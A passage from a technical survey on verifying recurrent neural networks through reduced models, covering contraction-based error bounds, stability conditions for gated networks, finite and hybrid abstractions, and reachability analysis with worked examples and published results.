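At each step, the network shrinks the previous distance between it and the model by the factor L, and the model's one-step error adds at most e. If they start at distance zero, their distance after t steps is at most e(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹), which is below e/(1 − L).

This makes ε = e/(1 − L) a valid precision. The relation containing all pairs of states at most ε apart is an approximate bisimulation, because the next distance is at most Lε + e = ε. If the initial states are more than ε apart, the precision is the distance between them instead. With Shakib's definition, the same reasoning gives τe/(1 − L) when τ is at least 1. Girard's ratio γ/λ is the continuous-time counterpart.

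The constant e must hold at every state the model can reach and for every permitted input. Finding e for a large network requires a verification tool rather than a formula. Only one of the two systems has to contract. If the model contracts but the network might not, the same argument works with e measured at the network's states.

The bound also covers models with fewer coordinates than the network. If a matrix C maps the model's state r to a network state Cr, the one-step error e is the largest value of ‖F(Cr, u) − C·M(r, u)‖, and Cr stays within e/(1 − L) of the network's state.

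The factor 1/(1 − L) is 2 for L = 0.5, 10 for L = 0.9 and 100 for L = 0.99. A network whose trajectories converge more slowly therefore needs a more accurate model for the same error bound.

### Unit A and its linearization

The precision found earlier for Unit A and its linearization y → 0.5y on [−1, 1] equals this bound. The unit's update has a maximum slope of L = 0.5, and the one-step error is largest at the ends of the interval, where e = 0.5(1 − tanh 1) ≈ 0.119, so e/(1 − L) ≈ 0.238.

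The linearization never exceeds 1, so Unit A never exceeds 1.238 and can't reach states above 1.3. A direct proof is shorter here, since the unit's update can't leave [−1, 1]. But the argument from the model uses only L, e and the model's behaviour, so it also works for networks that are too complicated to check directly.

When both systems start from the same state, the true gap is at most 0.119, half the bound. The bound assumes the largest error at every step, but the linearization moves towards 0, where its error is small. After one step it lies in [−0.5, 0.5], where the one-step error is at most 0.019. The gap after two steps is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.119 + 0.019 ≈ 0.079, and the limits for later steps are smaller still. Recomputing e at each step over only the states the model can then occupy therefore gives the sharp value, 0.119.

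### Weight norms and matrix inequalities

The network h → tanh(Wh + Bu + b) is contracting if ‖W‖ < 1, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Since tanh never increases the distance between two numbers, the update contracts at rate L = ‖W‖. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) traces this condition to work from 1994.

A network can fail the test and still contract in a different measure of distance. For example, a two-neuron network with W = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5], where the semicolon separates the rows, has spectral norm 2.12 and fails. In a weighted norm that multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the off-diagonal 2 becomes 0.2 and the network contracts at rate 0.61. The precision is looser, because an error of e in the ordinary norm can be as large as 10e in the weighted norm. The bound becomes 10e/(1 − 0.61), or about 26e.

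Software can search for the weights. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives matrix inequalities for networks x → Ψ(Wx + Bu), where Ψ applies an activation function to each coordinate. If the slopes of the activation functions lie between −1 and 1, it is enough to find a positive diagonal matrix Q with WᵀQW ≤ L²Q, meaning that L²Q − WᵀQW has no negative eigenvalues. The example above meets this condition with Q = diag(1, 100).

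Functions such as tanh and ReLU never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. For them, Gokhale and colleagues use the weaker condition

[−L²P, WᵀQ; QW, P − 2Q] ≤ 0,

where Q is again diagonal but P can be any positive definite matrix. The network then contracts in the norm √(xᵀPx). For a fixed rate, a change of variables turns the search for P, Q and W into a convex problem.

The two conditions differ greatly in continuous time. The neuron dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx) passes the general test only if w lies between −1 and 1, but it passes the test for non-decreasing functions whenever w is below 1. A strongly negative weight helps shrink any difference between two states.

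The same effect gives a better bound for the two neurons that Donnarumma and colleagues compared, which follow dy/dt = −y + wσ(y) with w = −15 and w = −16. This bound is calculated from their equations, assuming both neurons start from the same value between −1 and 1.

- While both states are in that range, the slope of σ is at least 0.196. A gap shrinks at a rate of at least 1 + 15 × 0.196 ≈ 3.9, while the difference in weights enlarges it at a rate of at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. This limits the gap to 0.73/3.9 ≈ 0.19.
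- Once the neuron with weight −16 drops below −1, the two rates are at least 2.6 and at most 0.27, which gives a smaller limit.

The bound of 0.19 is slightly below the 0.20 from the sum-of-squares program. It also holds for the sigmoid networks themselves, not just for polynomial approximations of them.

Gokhale and colleagues also give a formula that generates every weight matrix satisfying their continuous-time condition for non-decreasing functions. They used it to train an eight-neuron model of two connected water tanks and then designed a controller for it. For image classification, they let the weights depend on the image and read the answer from the network's resting state. With 134,000 parameters, the model reached 78.27 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against 74.0 per cent for an earlier equilibrium network with 172,000. Neither task requires the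 network to retain information about its starting state, so these results don't show that contraction is harmless in general.

### Gated networks

A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, mixes its old state with a new candidate:

x⁺ = z∘x + (1 − z)∘tanh(W_r u + U_r(f∘x) + b_r).

Here ∘ denotes coordinatewise multiplication, and the gates z and f are sigmoid functions of the input and the state. A single weight norm is not enough, because different states also have different gate values.

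Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, proved that such a layer is incrementally input-to-state stable if

‖U_r‖(¼‖U_f‖ + σ̄_f) < 1 − ¼·‖U_z‖(1 + φ̄_r)/(1 − σ̄_z).

Inputs and starting states must lie between −1 and 1. In this condition, ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. σ̄_f, σ̄_z and φ̄_r are upper limits, computed from the weights, on the two gates and the candidate. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. A network with several layers is incrementally stable if every layer meets the condition.

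The condition is strict. A GRU with one unit, one input, all weights equal to 0.5 and no biases fails it, with 0.43 on the left side and 0.18 on the right. Yet a numerical scan of the unit's update over all permitted states and inputs gives slopes between about 0.2 and 0.84, which indicates that it contracts. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of such GRU conditions to their worst-case norm bounds and global limits on slopes.

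Bonassi and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated system of four water tanks fed by two pumps. They trained a network with three layers of seven units, once with a penalty for violating the condition and once without it.

| Training | Average fit on test data | Epochs | Left side minus right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the stability penalty | 97.05% | 640 | Below −0.05 in every layer |
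| Without it | 97.21% | 383 | Above 3,000 |

The penalty slowed training but barely changed the fit. The tank system appeared incrementally stable in 2,000 random simulations, so the constraint suited the task. The figure of 3,000 shows how far ordinary training can leave a network from meeting the condition, but it doesn't prove that the unconstrained network fails to contract.

In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) derived a similar condition for a simpler unit with one gate and two thirds as many parameters as a GRU. They point out that standard initial weights are likely to violate it. The usual choice of orthogonal recurrent matrices and gate biases of 1 always does. The absolute values in each row of an orthogonal matrix sum to at least 1, so two of the terms in the condition add up to at least 1.6, while the whole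 sum must stay below 1. They therefore move the initial weights into the permitted region before training and penalize violations during training. They can also project the weights after every update, but this guarantees only bounded states, not incremental stability. On Silverbox, a benchmark recorded from an electronic circuit, their stable network captured the dynamics, while the other stable recurrent networks they tried did not converge to a reliable model.

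Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have more gates than GRUs and a separate memory cell. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) collects conditions for both. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier LSTM condition by using a tighter description of the states the network can occupy. The error bound also needs a usable value of L, which a certificate of incremental stability doesn't always provide.

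### Networks that contract by construction

Recurrent equilibrium networks, the class that Shakib reduced by projection, avoid the need for a test after training. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives their equations as

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,  w = σ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u).

The vector w appears on both sides of its equation, so the network must solve for it at every step. If the weights satisfy a single matrix inequality, a solution exists and the network is contracting. A separate construction turns any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality, so the network stays contracting throughout ordinary gradient descent.

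According to *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025), this class of networks includes all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks, and can approximate any contracting system with bounded sensitivity to its inputs. However, solving for w is slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces this step with a feedforward network whose outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. Training and inference were up to ten times faster, with similar performance on system identification, control and image tasks.

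These designs help in a proof because the rate L and the norm can come from the construction, so only the one-step error remains to be found.

### Finite models and the size of their grids

Contraction also lets us replace a network with a finite transition system, which a computer can search exhaustively. The states of the finite model are the points of a grid with spacing η over the state space, and each transition applies the network's update and then rounds to the nearest grid point. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, rounding adds an error of at most η/2. The finite model is therefore a reduced model with e = η/2, and its precision is η/(2(1 − L)).

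Pola and colleagues proved the general result for continuous-time systems. Every incrementally globally asymptotically stable system on a bounded state space has a finite approximately bisimilar model of any chosen precision ε. Observe the system at intervals of τ, and let μ be the error from replacing its inputs with a selected set. The model has precision ε if

β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε.

Over one interval, a distance of ε shrinks to at most β(ε, τ), which leaves room for the errors from the inputs and the grid. The inequality can always be satisfied with a long enough interval and a fine enough grid. The definition allows matching transitions to have different labels, so a selected set of inputs can represent all of them.

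They applied a version of this theorem to a pendulum with friction, limiting its angle and velocity to between −1 and 1. For a precision of 0.25, they used an interval of 2 seconds and a grid spacing of 0.4, which gives only 25 states. The motor torque needed a much finer spacing of 0.00015, or about 20,000 values.

Some form of stability assumption is hard to avoid. Pola and colleagues show that dx/dt = x has no finite or countable model of any precision. Such a model would have to pair two different initial states with the same model state, but the trajectories from those initial states move arbitrarily far apart.

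The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. For a network with states between −1 and 1 in every coordinate and a precision of 0.1, the grid spacing is 0.2(1 − L), which gives 21 points per coordinate for L = 0.5 and 101 for L = 0.9.

| State coordinates | Grid points, L = 0.5 | Grid points, L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 9,261 | 1,030,301 |
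| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³² | 2.7 × 10²⁰⁰ |

If each move of the model covers several network updates, the network contracts more per move, so the spacing can be wider. But the spacing must stay below 2ε, which still leaves more than ten points per coordinate, so the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

A network with 100 units must therefore be reduced before it can be put on a grid. Suppose a two-coordinate model matches the network with precision 0.1 and contracts at rate 0.5 on the same range. If a grid of 441 points matches this model with precision 0.1, it describes the network with precision 0.2, because the precisions add.

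*Compositional Symbolic Models for Networks of Incrementally Stable Control Systems* (Pola, Pepe and Di Benedetto, 2014) reduces the computation needed by building a separate finite model for each part of a system and connecting them. The computation then grows only linearly with the number of parts, provided that the feedback between them satisfies small-gain conditions. However, each part's model uses the states of the parts connected to it as labels, so the number of labels would grow exponentially in a densely connected recurrent network.

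### What contraction costs

A contracting network can't have two resting states under the same input. If h* and k* are both resting states, then

‖h* − k*‖ = ‖F(h*, u) − F(k*, u)‖ ≤ L‖h* − k*‖,

which is possible only if the distance is 0. The three-bit memory network of Sussillo and Barak, with its eight attractors under zero input, therefore can't be contracting in any norm.

Such a network can still hold information for a while, but an initial difference in state shrinks to at most L times its size at each step. With L = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the difference remains after 44 steps, and with L = 0.99, after 459. As *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) points out, the state in the long run depends only on the inputs, not on where the network started. The influence of old inputs also fades. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) shows that contraction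 gives echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed during training, an exponentially fading memory.

Miller and Hardt asked whether this loss matters in practice. They proved that a contracting network is close to a feedforward one that sees only the last k inputs. If the inputs can change the state by at most b in one step, the two states differ by at most ε when

k ≥ log(b/((1 − L)ε))/log(1/L).

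For b = 1 and ε = 0.01, this requires 8 inputs when L = 0.5, 66 when L = 0.9 and 917 when L = 0.99. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent finds nearly the same solution for both networks.

They trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on four tasks, first without constraints and then with projections that forced the weights to satisfy a stability condition. They didn't retune the other training settings for the stable versions.

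| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

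Enforcing stability barely hurt the plain networks' performance, but the stable LSTMs were clearly worse than the unconstrained ones at predicting words and characters. Miller and Hardt argue that this gap overstates how much stability hurts performance. Their stability condition for LSTMs is restrictive, and the unconstrained LSTMs seemed to contract on real text when Miller and Hardt compared states many steps apart, about 80 for characters and 100 for words. They conjecture that feedforward networks can approximate all recurrent networks trained in practice.

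The evidence for contraction on real text is not a proof, because Miller and Hardt used gradient ascent to search for pairs of hidden states that move apart, and this can miss the worst pair. A safety argument also has to cover inputs absent from the data. The conjecture is hard to reconcile with the three-bit memory task, where the correct output can depend on a pulse from arbitrarily long ago.

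Later work has looked at which tasks suit networks with fading memory. The water-tank results of Bonassi and colleagues suggest that a stability constraint does little harm when the modelled system is itself stable. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studies a different kind of stability, in which small changes to the weights cause only small changes in the approximation error, however many hidden units the network has. Such approximations exist for linear targets whose memory decays exponentially. For a target with slower, polynomial decay, larger networks tolerated only smaller weight changes, which suggests that no stable approximation exists.

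The bound e/(1 − L) therefore suits networks that filter or track their recent inputs. Networks that store a choice or a quantity need a weaker condition, such as contraction within each basin.

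## Putting the approximation error into the reduced model

A network that stores a bit can't contract, so the bound e/(1 − L) doesn't apply to it. There is another way to get from a one-step error to a proof, and it doesn't require the network and the model to stay close. Let M be the model's update, and let e be its one-step error over a set D of states and all permitted inputs. Now enlarge the model by adding a disturbance d(t):

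z(t+1) = M(z(t), u(t)) + d(t),  ‖d(t)‖ ≤ e.

The disturbance can take any value up to size e at every step, so the enlarged model has many runs from each starting state. One of them is the network's own run, because setting d(t) = F(h(t), u(t)) − M(h(t), u(t)) reproduces the network's next state exactly, and this difference has size at most e while h(t) is in D.

The relation that pairs every state with itself is therefore an exact simulation of the network by the enlarged model. The argument assumes no stability property of either system. The simulation holds in one direction only, because the enlarged model also has runs that the network can't match. If no run of the enlarged model is unsafe, the network is safe, but an unsafe run of the model may be a false alarm.

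The disturbance also prevents the false proof from the first section, where the shifted copy x → tanh(2x + 0.01) passed a safety check that Unit B fails. With a disturbance of up to 0.01, the copy can move from −0.005 to −0.01, then to −0.02, and eventually past −0.5, so it no longer passes the check.

### Unit B with three straight pieces

The calculations for Unit B in this section are worked examples, not published results. Let clip(z) be z cut off at −1 and 1, so that the earlier three-piece model of Unit B is x → clip(2x). With a disturbance as large as its one-step error, 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238, it becomes

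x → clip(2x) + d,  |d| ≤ 0.238.

A positive start must stay positive if its lowest run, in which d is always −0.238, stays positive. Between 0 and 0.5, the lowest next state is 2x − 0.238, which is above x only if x is above 0.238. From 0.3, the lowest run goes through 0.362, 0.485 and 0.731 to 0.762, where it stays. Every start from 0.239 up stays positive in the enlarged model, and therefore in Unit B.

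From 0.2, the lowest run is 0.162, 0.085, −0.069, which falls below zero, so the check is inconclusive. Unit B stays positive from this start, as it does from every positive start, but the model is too coarse to prove it.

Properties with deadlines also carry over, and they need no margin because the network's run is itself one of the model's runs. The model's lowest run from 0.4 is 0.562, 0.762, 0.762 and so on, which proves that Unit B rises above 0.7 within two steps and stays there.

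The undecided band narrows as the number of pieces increases. The last three models in the table join points on tanh(z) between z = −3 and z = 3, spaced 1, 0.5 and 0.25 apart respectively. All three are flat outside that range.

| Linear pieces | One-step error e | Starts proved to stay positive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.239 and above |
| 7 | 0.082 | 0.157 and above |
| 13 | 0.023 | 0.028 and above |
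| 25 | 0.006 | 0.0063 and above |

Halving the spacing divides the error by roughly four. In larger networks, the numbers of pieces for each unit multiply, so ten tanh units with 13 pieces each have up to 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion, combinations.

A cheaper remedy is to let the error bound vary with the state. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* allows this, with a separate bound for each part of the state space. For the three-piece model of Unit B, four bounds are enough:

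| Distance of x from 0 | Error bound | Lowest next state from a positive x in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0.0027 | 2x − 0.0027 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.096 | 0.304 |
| Above 0.35 | 0.239 | 0.461 |

Every trajectory that starts above 0.0027 now stays positive. This leaves a narrower undecided band than the 25-piece model does, although this model still has only three pieces.

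### Hybridization

Control engineers have long used this construction, which they call hybridization, for nonlinear differential equations. They divide the region of interest into cells and replace the law of motion in each cell with a linear one plus a disturbance that covers the local error. The result is a hybrid automaton, a finite graph in which each node, called a mode, has its own law of motion and the arrows show when the system can switch modes.

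The division into cells requires the most computation. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe note in *Neural Abstractions* (2022) that the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially as the grid gets finer, while tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

The reduced model can also be finite. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Pola and Di Benedetto, 2012) builds such a model for piecewise affine systems, which include recurrent networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. Each state of the finite model is a cell of the original state space. The model can move from one cell to another if at least one state in the first can reach the second in one step under some permitted input. It then simulates the original system with a precision no larger than the diameter of its largest cell.

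The grids in the previous section needed contraction because they had to match the network in both directions, but a one-way finite model doesn't need it. To improve the precision, Pola and Di Benedetto refine the cells in rounds. Each round splits every cell according to where its states can go next, then splits the parts until the largest diameter has shrunk by a fixed factor. The precision bound therefore tends to zero, but the number of cells can grow quickly.

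A small precision doesn't remove every false alarm. Under x → 2x, a cell that contains 0 in its interior can lead to cells on both sides of it, so the finite model can go from a small positive start in that cell to a negative state, which the map never does. Smaller cells narrow the range of starts affected, as using more pieces did for Unit B.

### Training the abstraction

Abate and colleagues use a neural network to determine the cells. They start with a known system dx/dt = f(x), possibly with a disturbance of size up to δ. They train a feedforward ReLU network N to approximate f and use dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, as the model. If ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ throughout the region of interest, every trajectory of the original system in that region is also a trajectory of the model.

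The method alternates between training and proof:

1. Gradient descent fits N to f at a finite set of sample states.
2. The solver dReal searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the permitted bound.
3. If it finds one, the method adds that state and others near it to the samples and returns to training.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, the method turns N into a hybrid automaton with one mode for each on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons that occurs in the region.

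The program fixes one neuron at a time and drops every branch whose region is empty, which avoids testing every possible pattern. The tool SpaceEx then computes the set of states the automaton can reach.

Abate and colleagues tested six low-dimensional systems with networks of 10 to 28 hidden neurons, which gave automata of 6 to 32 modes. They proved all six safe over time horizons of 1 to 2 units, taking 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow*, an established tool that works directly on the nonlinear equations, proved two of them safe in 1.3 and 62 seconds, faster than the 215 and 219 seconds Abate and colleagues needed. Its error bounds blew up on a third system, and it gave no result on the other three. At least two of those three have equations with infinite derivatives at some states, which breaks methods that rely on derivatives.

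Simpler laws of motion are easier to check but need a larger error term. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, compare the piecewise-linear form with a piecewise-constant one and a smooth one built from sigmoids. The piecewise-constant network has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train it. They instead use particle swarm optimization, a search method that can minimize the largest sampled error directly. They also abstract neural ODEs, which are differential equations whose right-hand side is a network, to compute their reachable sets faster. This is close to reducing a continuous-time recurrent network.

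Certification was the slowest step for Abate and colleagues. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* speeds it up by replacing the nonlinear solver, and also covers discrete-time systems. The program divides the region into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with its linearization at the centre, plus an interval that provably contains the remainder. The tool Marabou then only has to compare N with linear functions. If Marabou finds a possible violation, the program evaluates the true f at that state. If the violation is real, the search ends there; otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again.

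This method handles systems with up to seven dimensions and much larger networks than the earlier solver-based methods do. It doesn't need a formula for f, only linear functions that bound f from above and below in each box. It could therefore also bound the one-step error of a reduced model, with the recurrent network's update as f and the reduced model as N.

### Coordinates that the model leaves out

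A reduced model usually has fewer coordinates than the network. The dropped coordinates still affect the kept ones, so the disturbance has to cover that effect. This requires a bound on the dropped coordinates that holds at every step.

Take a two-coordinate network:

x → tanh(2x + 0.5y),  y → 0.5y + 0.1x.

The reduced model keeps only x and updates it by x → tanh(2x) + d, where d accounts for the error from dropping y. Since tanh never increases the difference between two inputs, this error is at most 0.5|y|. If y is unrestricted, this bound is not finite over all states. From x = 0.5 and y = −10, the full network sends x to −0.999 in one step.

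Suppose instead that the network starts with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 0.2. After one update, |x| is still below 1, and |y| is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The network therefore can't leave this invariant set, and the bound |d| ≤ 0.1 is enough at all times. We can then use the one-coordinate model to prove that x stays positive from every start in the set with x ≥ 0.103, because tanh(0.206) − 0.1 is above 0.103.

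The bound on y relied on a bound on x. The argument isn't circular, because a single update maps the whole set into itself and induction extends this to the remaining steps. It would be circular to assume |y| ≤ 0.2 because y stayed in that range during test runs.

In a network that applies tanh to every unit's output, the box from −1 to 1 is always invariant, but it may be far too large to be useful. A hundred dropped units, each with a weight of 0.1 to a kept unit, could contribute up to 10 to that unit's input. In that case, a useful model needs a smaller invariant set or a projection whose dropped directions stay small. ReLU networks don't automatically have a bounded invariant box.

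The set D raises the same problem, because a neural abstraction covers trajectories only while they remain in D, where the solver certified the error. To extend a proof to all times, one must also show that the network's state never leaves D.

### Computing the one-step error between two networks

When the reduced model is itself a network, a reachability tool can compute the error. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, merge two feedforward networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs in a final layer. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with layers that copy their input. The precision ε is the merged network's largest output over all permitted inputs.

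Feedforward networks have no state, so for them approximate bisimulation means only that equal inputs give outputs at most ε apart. For recurrent networks, merging the two updates F and M and treating the state and input together as the merged network's input gives the one-step error e.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each original network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each compressed one has two layers of ten. They enlarged the unsafe set by ε and checked one safety property on 27 compressed networks.

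| Result for the compressed network | Number of networks | Range of ε | Total time to check the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves the original safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 seconds |
| Inconclusive, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 seconds |
| Inconclusive, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 seconds |

Checking all 27 compressed networks took 13 seconds, against 2,238 for the originals. But the nine inconclusive cases still require checking the originals, which brings the total to 1,805 seconds, 19 per cent less than checking the originals alone. (These totals are sums of the published times.) This excludes the time to compute ε, which Xiang and Shao don't list. The merged network contains the whole original network, so computing ε may take as long as checking the original directly. The approach makes more sense when one value of ε can be used to check many properties.

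Prabhakar avoids a reachability computation by deriving a bound from the weights. Suppose neurons may merge when their biases, and their total incoming weights from each merged group, differ by at most δ. If the values entering a layer are off by at most ε, the values leaving it are off by at most aε + b. For activation functions with slope at most 1,

a = (neurons in the previous layer) × (largest absolute weight),
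b = ((merged groups in the previous layer) × (largest incoming value) + 1) × δ.

Prabhakar's proof also allows for merged neurons drifting apart from each other, which doubles the error passed to the next layer. Starting with no error, the recursion gives b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1) after k layers. (The theorem prints 2/a in place of 2a, which doesn't follow from the recursion.)

The bound is quick to compute but grows fast with depth. With ten neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 10, so the bound for five layers is 11,111b. For an unrolled recurrent network with bounded states, the bound stays finite over unlimited time only if 2a is below 1, a much stronger requirement than contraction. The choice of which neurons to merge can also be ambiguous. With δ = 0.2, a neuron with incoming weight 1.0 can merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but the three can't all merge together, so there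 may be no single best reduction. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. Take x → tanh(2x) and x → tanh(2.01x) for x between 0 and 1. Both output ranges run from 0 to about 0.96, so comparing them shows only that the outputs are at most about 0.97 apart. The inputs to tanh differ by at most 0.01, so tracking the difference shows that the outputs do too. *Revisiting Differential Verification (2024)* computes three sets for a pair of feedforward networks, one for each network and one for the difference. If the difference set stays within ε, the two networks agree to within ε.

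An earlier tool, DiffRNN, extended differential verification to pairs of recurrent networks with similar structure, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights, over fixed-length input sequences. The differences between corresponding neurons in such a pair stay small. A two-dimensional explanation of a hundred-unit network has no such correspondence, so the method would lose much of its advantage there.

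### Checking the recurrent network directly

An alternative to reduction is to verify the full network directly. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unroll the network over time and express the question of whether a property holds as a mixed-integer linear program. Each rectifier has a binary variable that records whether it is on. The solver either proves the property or returns a run that violates it.

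Their network had 16 hidden units and controlled a pendulum, and they checked it over up to eight steps. With the better of their two unrolling methods, the program grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight. The method found a real fault in the network. When the pendulum started upright and at rest, the network kept pushing in the same direction instead of correcting, and the pendulum fell.

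Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid unrolling by computing the reachable states of each layer from those at the previous step. To verify behaviour over unlimited time, they compute a set containing every action the network could take while its environment stays in a safe set, then check that none of these actions can take the environment out of the safe set. Passing this check proves that the environment can't leave the safe set, but failing it is inconclusive because the unsafe action might be one the network never takes in that situation. Their paper is an extended abstract without experiments.

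The work closest to neuroscience is *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), in which Zhang, Shinn and colleagues trained a seven-neuron ReLU network on a version of a task where a person or animal watches moving dots and reports their overall direction. A trial has 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 for the response. The network should answer +1 or −1 to match the sign of the evidence.

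Their basic method represents the reachable states as a collection of polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides). Each update can split a polytope into several, one for each combination of active rectifiers, so the number can grow very quickly. They tried two remedies. One replaces each group of polytopes with a single larger one, and returns to the exact polytopes if the result is inconclusive. The other enlarges a polytope until it is invariant, meaning that it contains its own image under one update for every permitted input in that phase of the task. If the enlarged polytope is still safe, the rest of the phase needs no further computation.

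The tests covered 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes for each, and checked whether the network always answers correctly when all the evidence lies in the range. NNV is a general tool for verifying neural networks.

| Method | Ranges settled, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Polytopes, kept exact | 23 |
| Polytopes, merged and refined | 25 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 19 |
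| NNV, approximate | 25 |

Simple interval bounds settled nineteen of the ranges. The invariant method settled all eight hard positive ranges but none of the three hard negative ones, where the polytopes had about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV settled those three in half a second each. In three ranges, all around the weakest positive evidence, the network doesn't always answer correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim that the network adds up evidence over time. If it does, one large sample shouldn't outweigh consistent evidence in the other direction. They checked 48 cases of this kind. The invariant method settled 23 and exact NNV settled 29, and each settled some that the other couldn't. A proof can address a scientific question about a network without a reduced model, at least when the network has seven neurons.

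Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, check temporal-logic properties of bounded-length input and output sequences. The number of polytope corners again rises steeply as they propagate sets through the network, so they enclose the polytopes in simpler ones. They also use random sampling to estimate how often a property holds, which can be useful when it doesn't always hold. Zhang and Xu's 2026 method, described in the first section, addresses the same problem.

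### When a reduction repays its error

A reduced model is most likely to help over long runs. Unrolling the seven-neuron network for 110 steps gives 770 rectifiers. Comparing one update of the network with one update of a three-rectifier model involves only ten, and the resulting e holds for any number of steps, provided the network stays in D. The same e can be reused to check other properties over the same states and inputs. For a single property over a few steps, the ACAS Xu times suggest that checking the original network may be just as quick. If an invariant of the full network is easy to find, as it was for many of the dot-task ranges, a reduced model may add nothing to the proof.

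The error also has to be small compared with the network's own motion. Near 0, Unit B moves a state x away from the separatrix by about |x| per step. A disturbance larger than that can push the state across the separatrix, which is why the three-piece model with a constant error of 0.238 left a wide band undecided. An error that is harmless where the network moves quickly can therefore make a proof fail near a fixed point or a slow point.

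The linearization x → 2x is most accurate near 0. It differs from Unit B by at most (8/3)|x|³, which is far smaller than |x| when x is small. The enlarged model can use this bound for the disturbance when |x| ≤ 0.5, and the flat pieces with an error of 0.238 beyond that. For x between 0 and 0.5, the lowest next state is then at least 2x − (8/3)x³, which is above x. For x beyond 0.5, it is at least 0.76. The enlarged model can therefore be used to prove that every positive start stays positive, which removes the undecided band.

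## Networks with several resting states or a line of them

The disturbance method gives only a one-way simulation. A dynamical explanation is usually a stronger claim, that one deterministic model has the same memories as the network and moves between them in the same way. The bound e/(1 − L) guarantees such a match only for contracting networks. Networks that store memories or decide between options are not contracting, so a small one-step error guarantees less for them. The calculations with Unit B below are worked examples, not published results.

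### Pairing each start with a slightly different one

The shifted copy z → tanh(2z + 0.02), used as a reduced model of Unit B, x → tanh(2x), has a one-step error of at most 0.02. The copy's separatrix lies at −0.02 instead of 0, and its stable resting states lie at about −0.9555 and 0.9595, each 0.002 above the unit's. If both systems start at −0.01, the unit starts below its separatrix and settles at about −0.9575, while the copy starts above its own and settles at about 0.9595, roughly 1.92 away.

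This doesn't rule out a bisimulation, because the definition requires every start of one system to have a partner among the starts of the other, but not an equal one. If both systems can start anywhere between −1 and 1 and receive no input, we can pair the unit's start at 0 with −0.02 in the other system, and its other starts near 0 with partners about 0.02 lower. The unit's start at −0.01 then has a partner at −0.03, and both runs settle at their negative resting states. The distance between the runs is 0.02 at first, 0.016 after five steps and 0.002 in the end.

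With a suitable pairing of the remaining starts, the precision is about 0.02, and no relation gives a smaller value. If the unit starts at 0, it stays there, and the copy stays within 0.9 of the unit only if the copy starts at −0.02.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Let F be the network's update and M the model's, and let φ be a continuous change of variables, with a continuous inverse, such that

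φ(F(x)) = M(φ(x)) and ‖φ(x) − x‖ ≤ ε for every state x.

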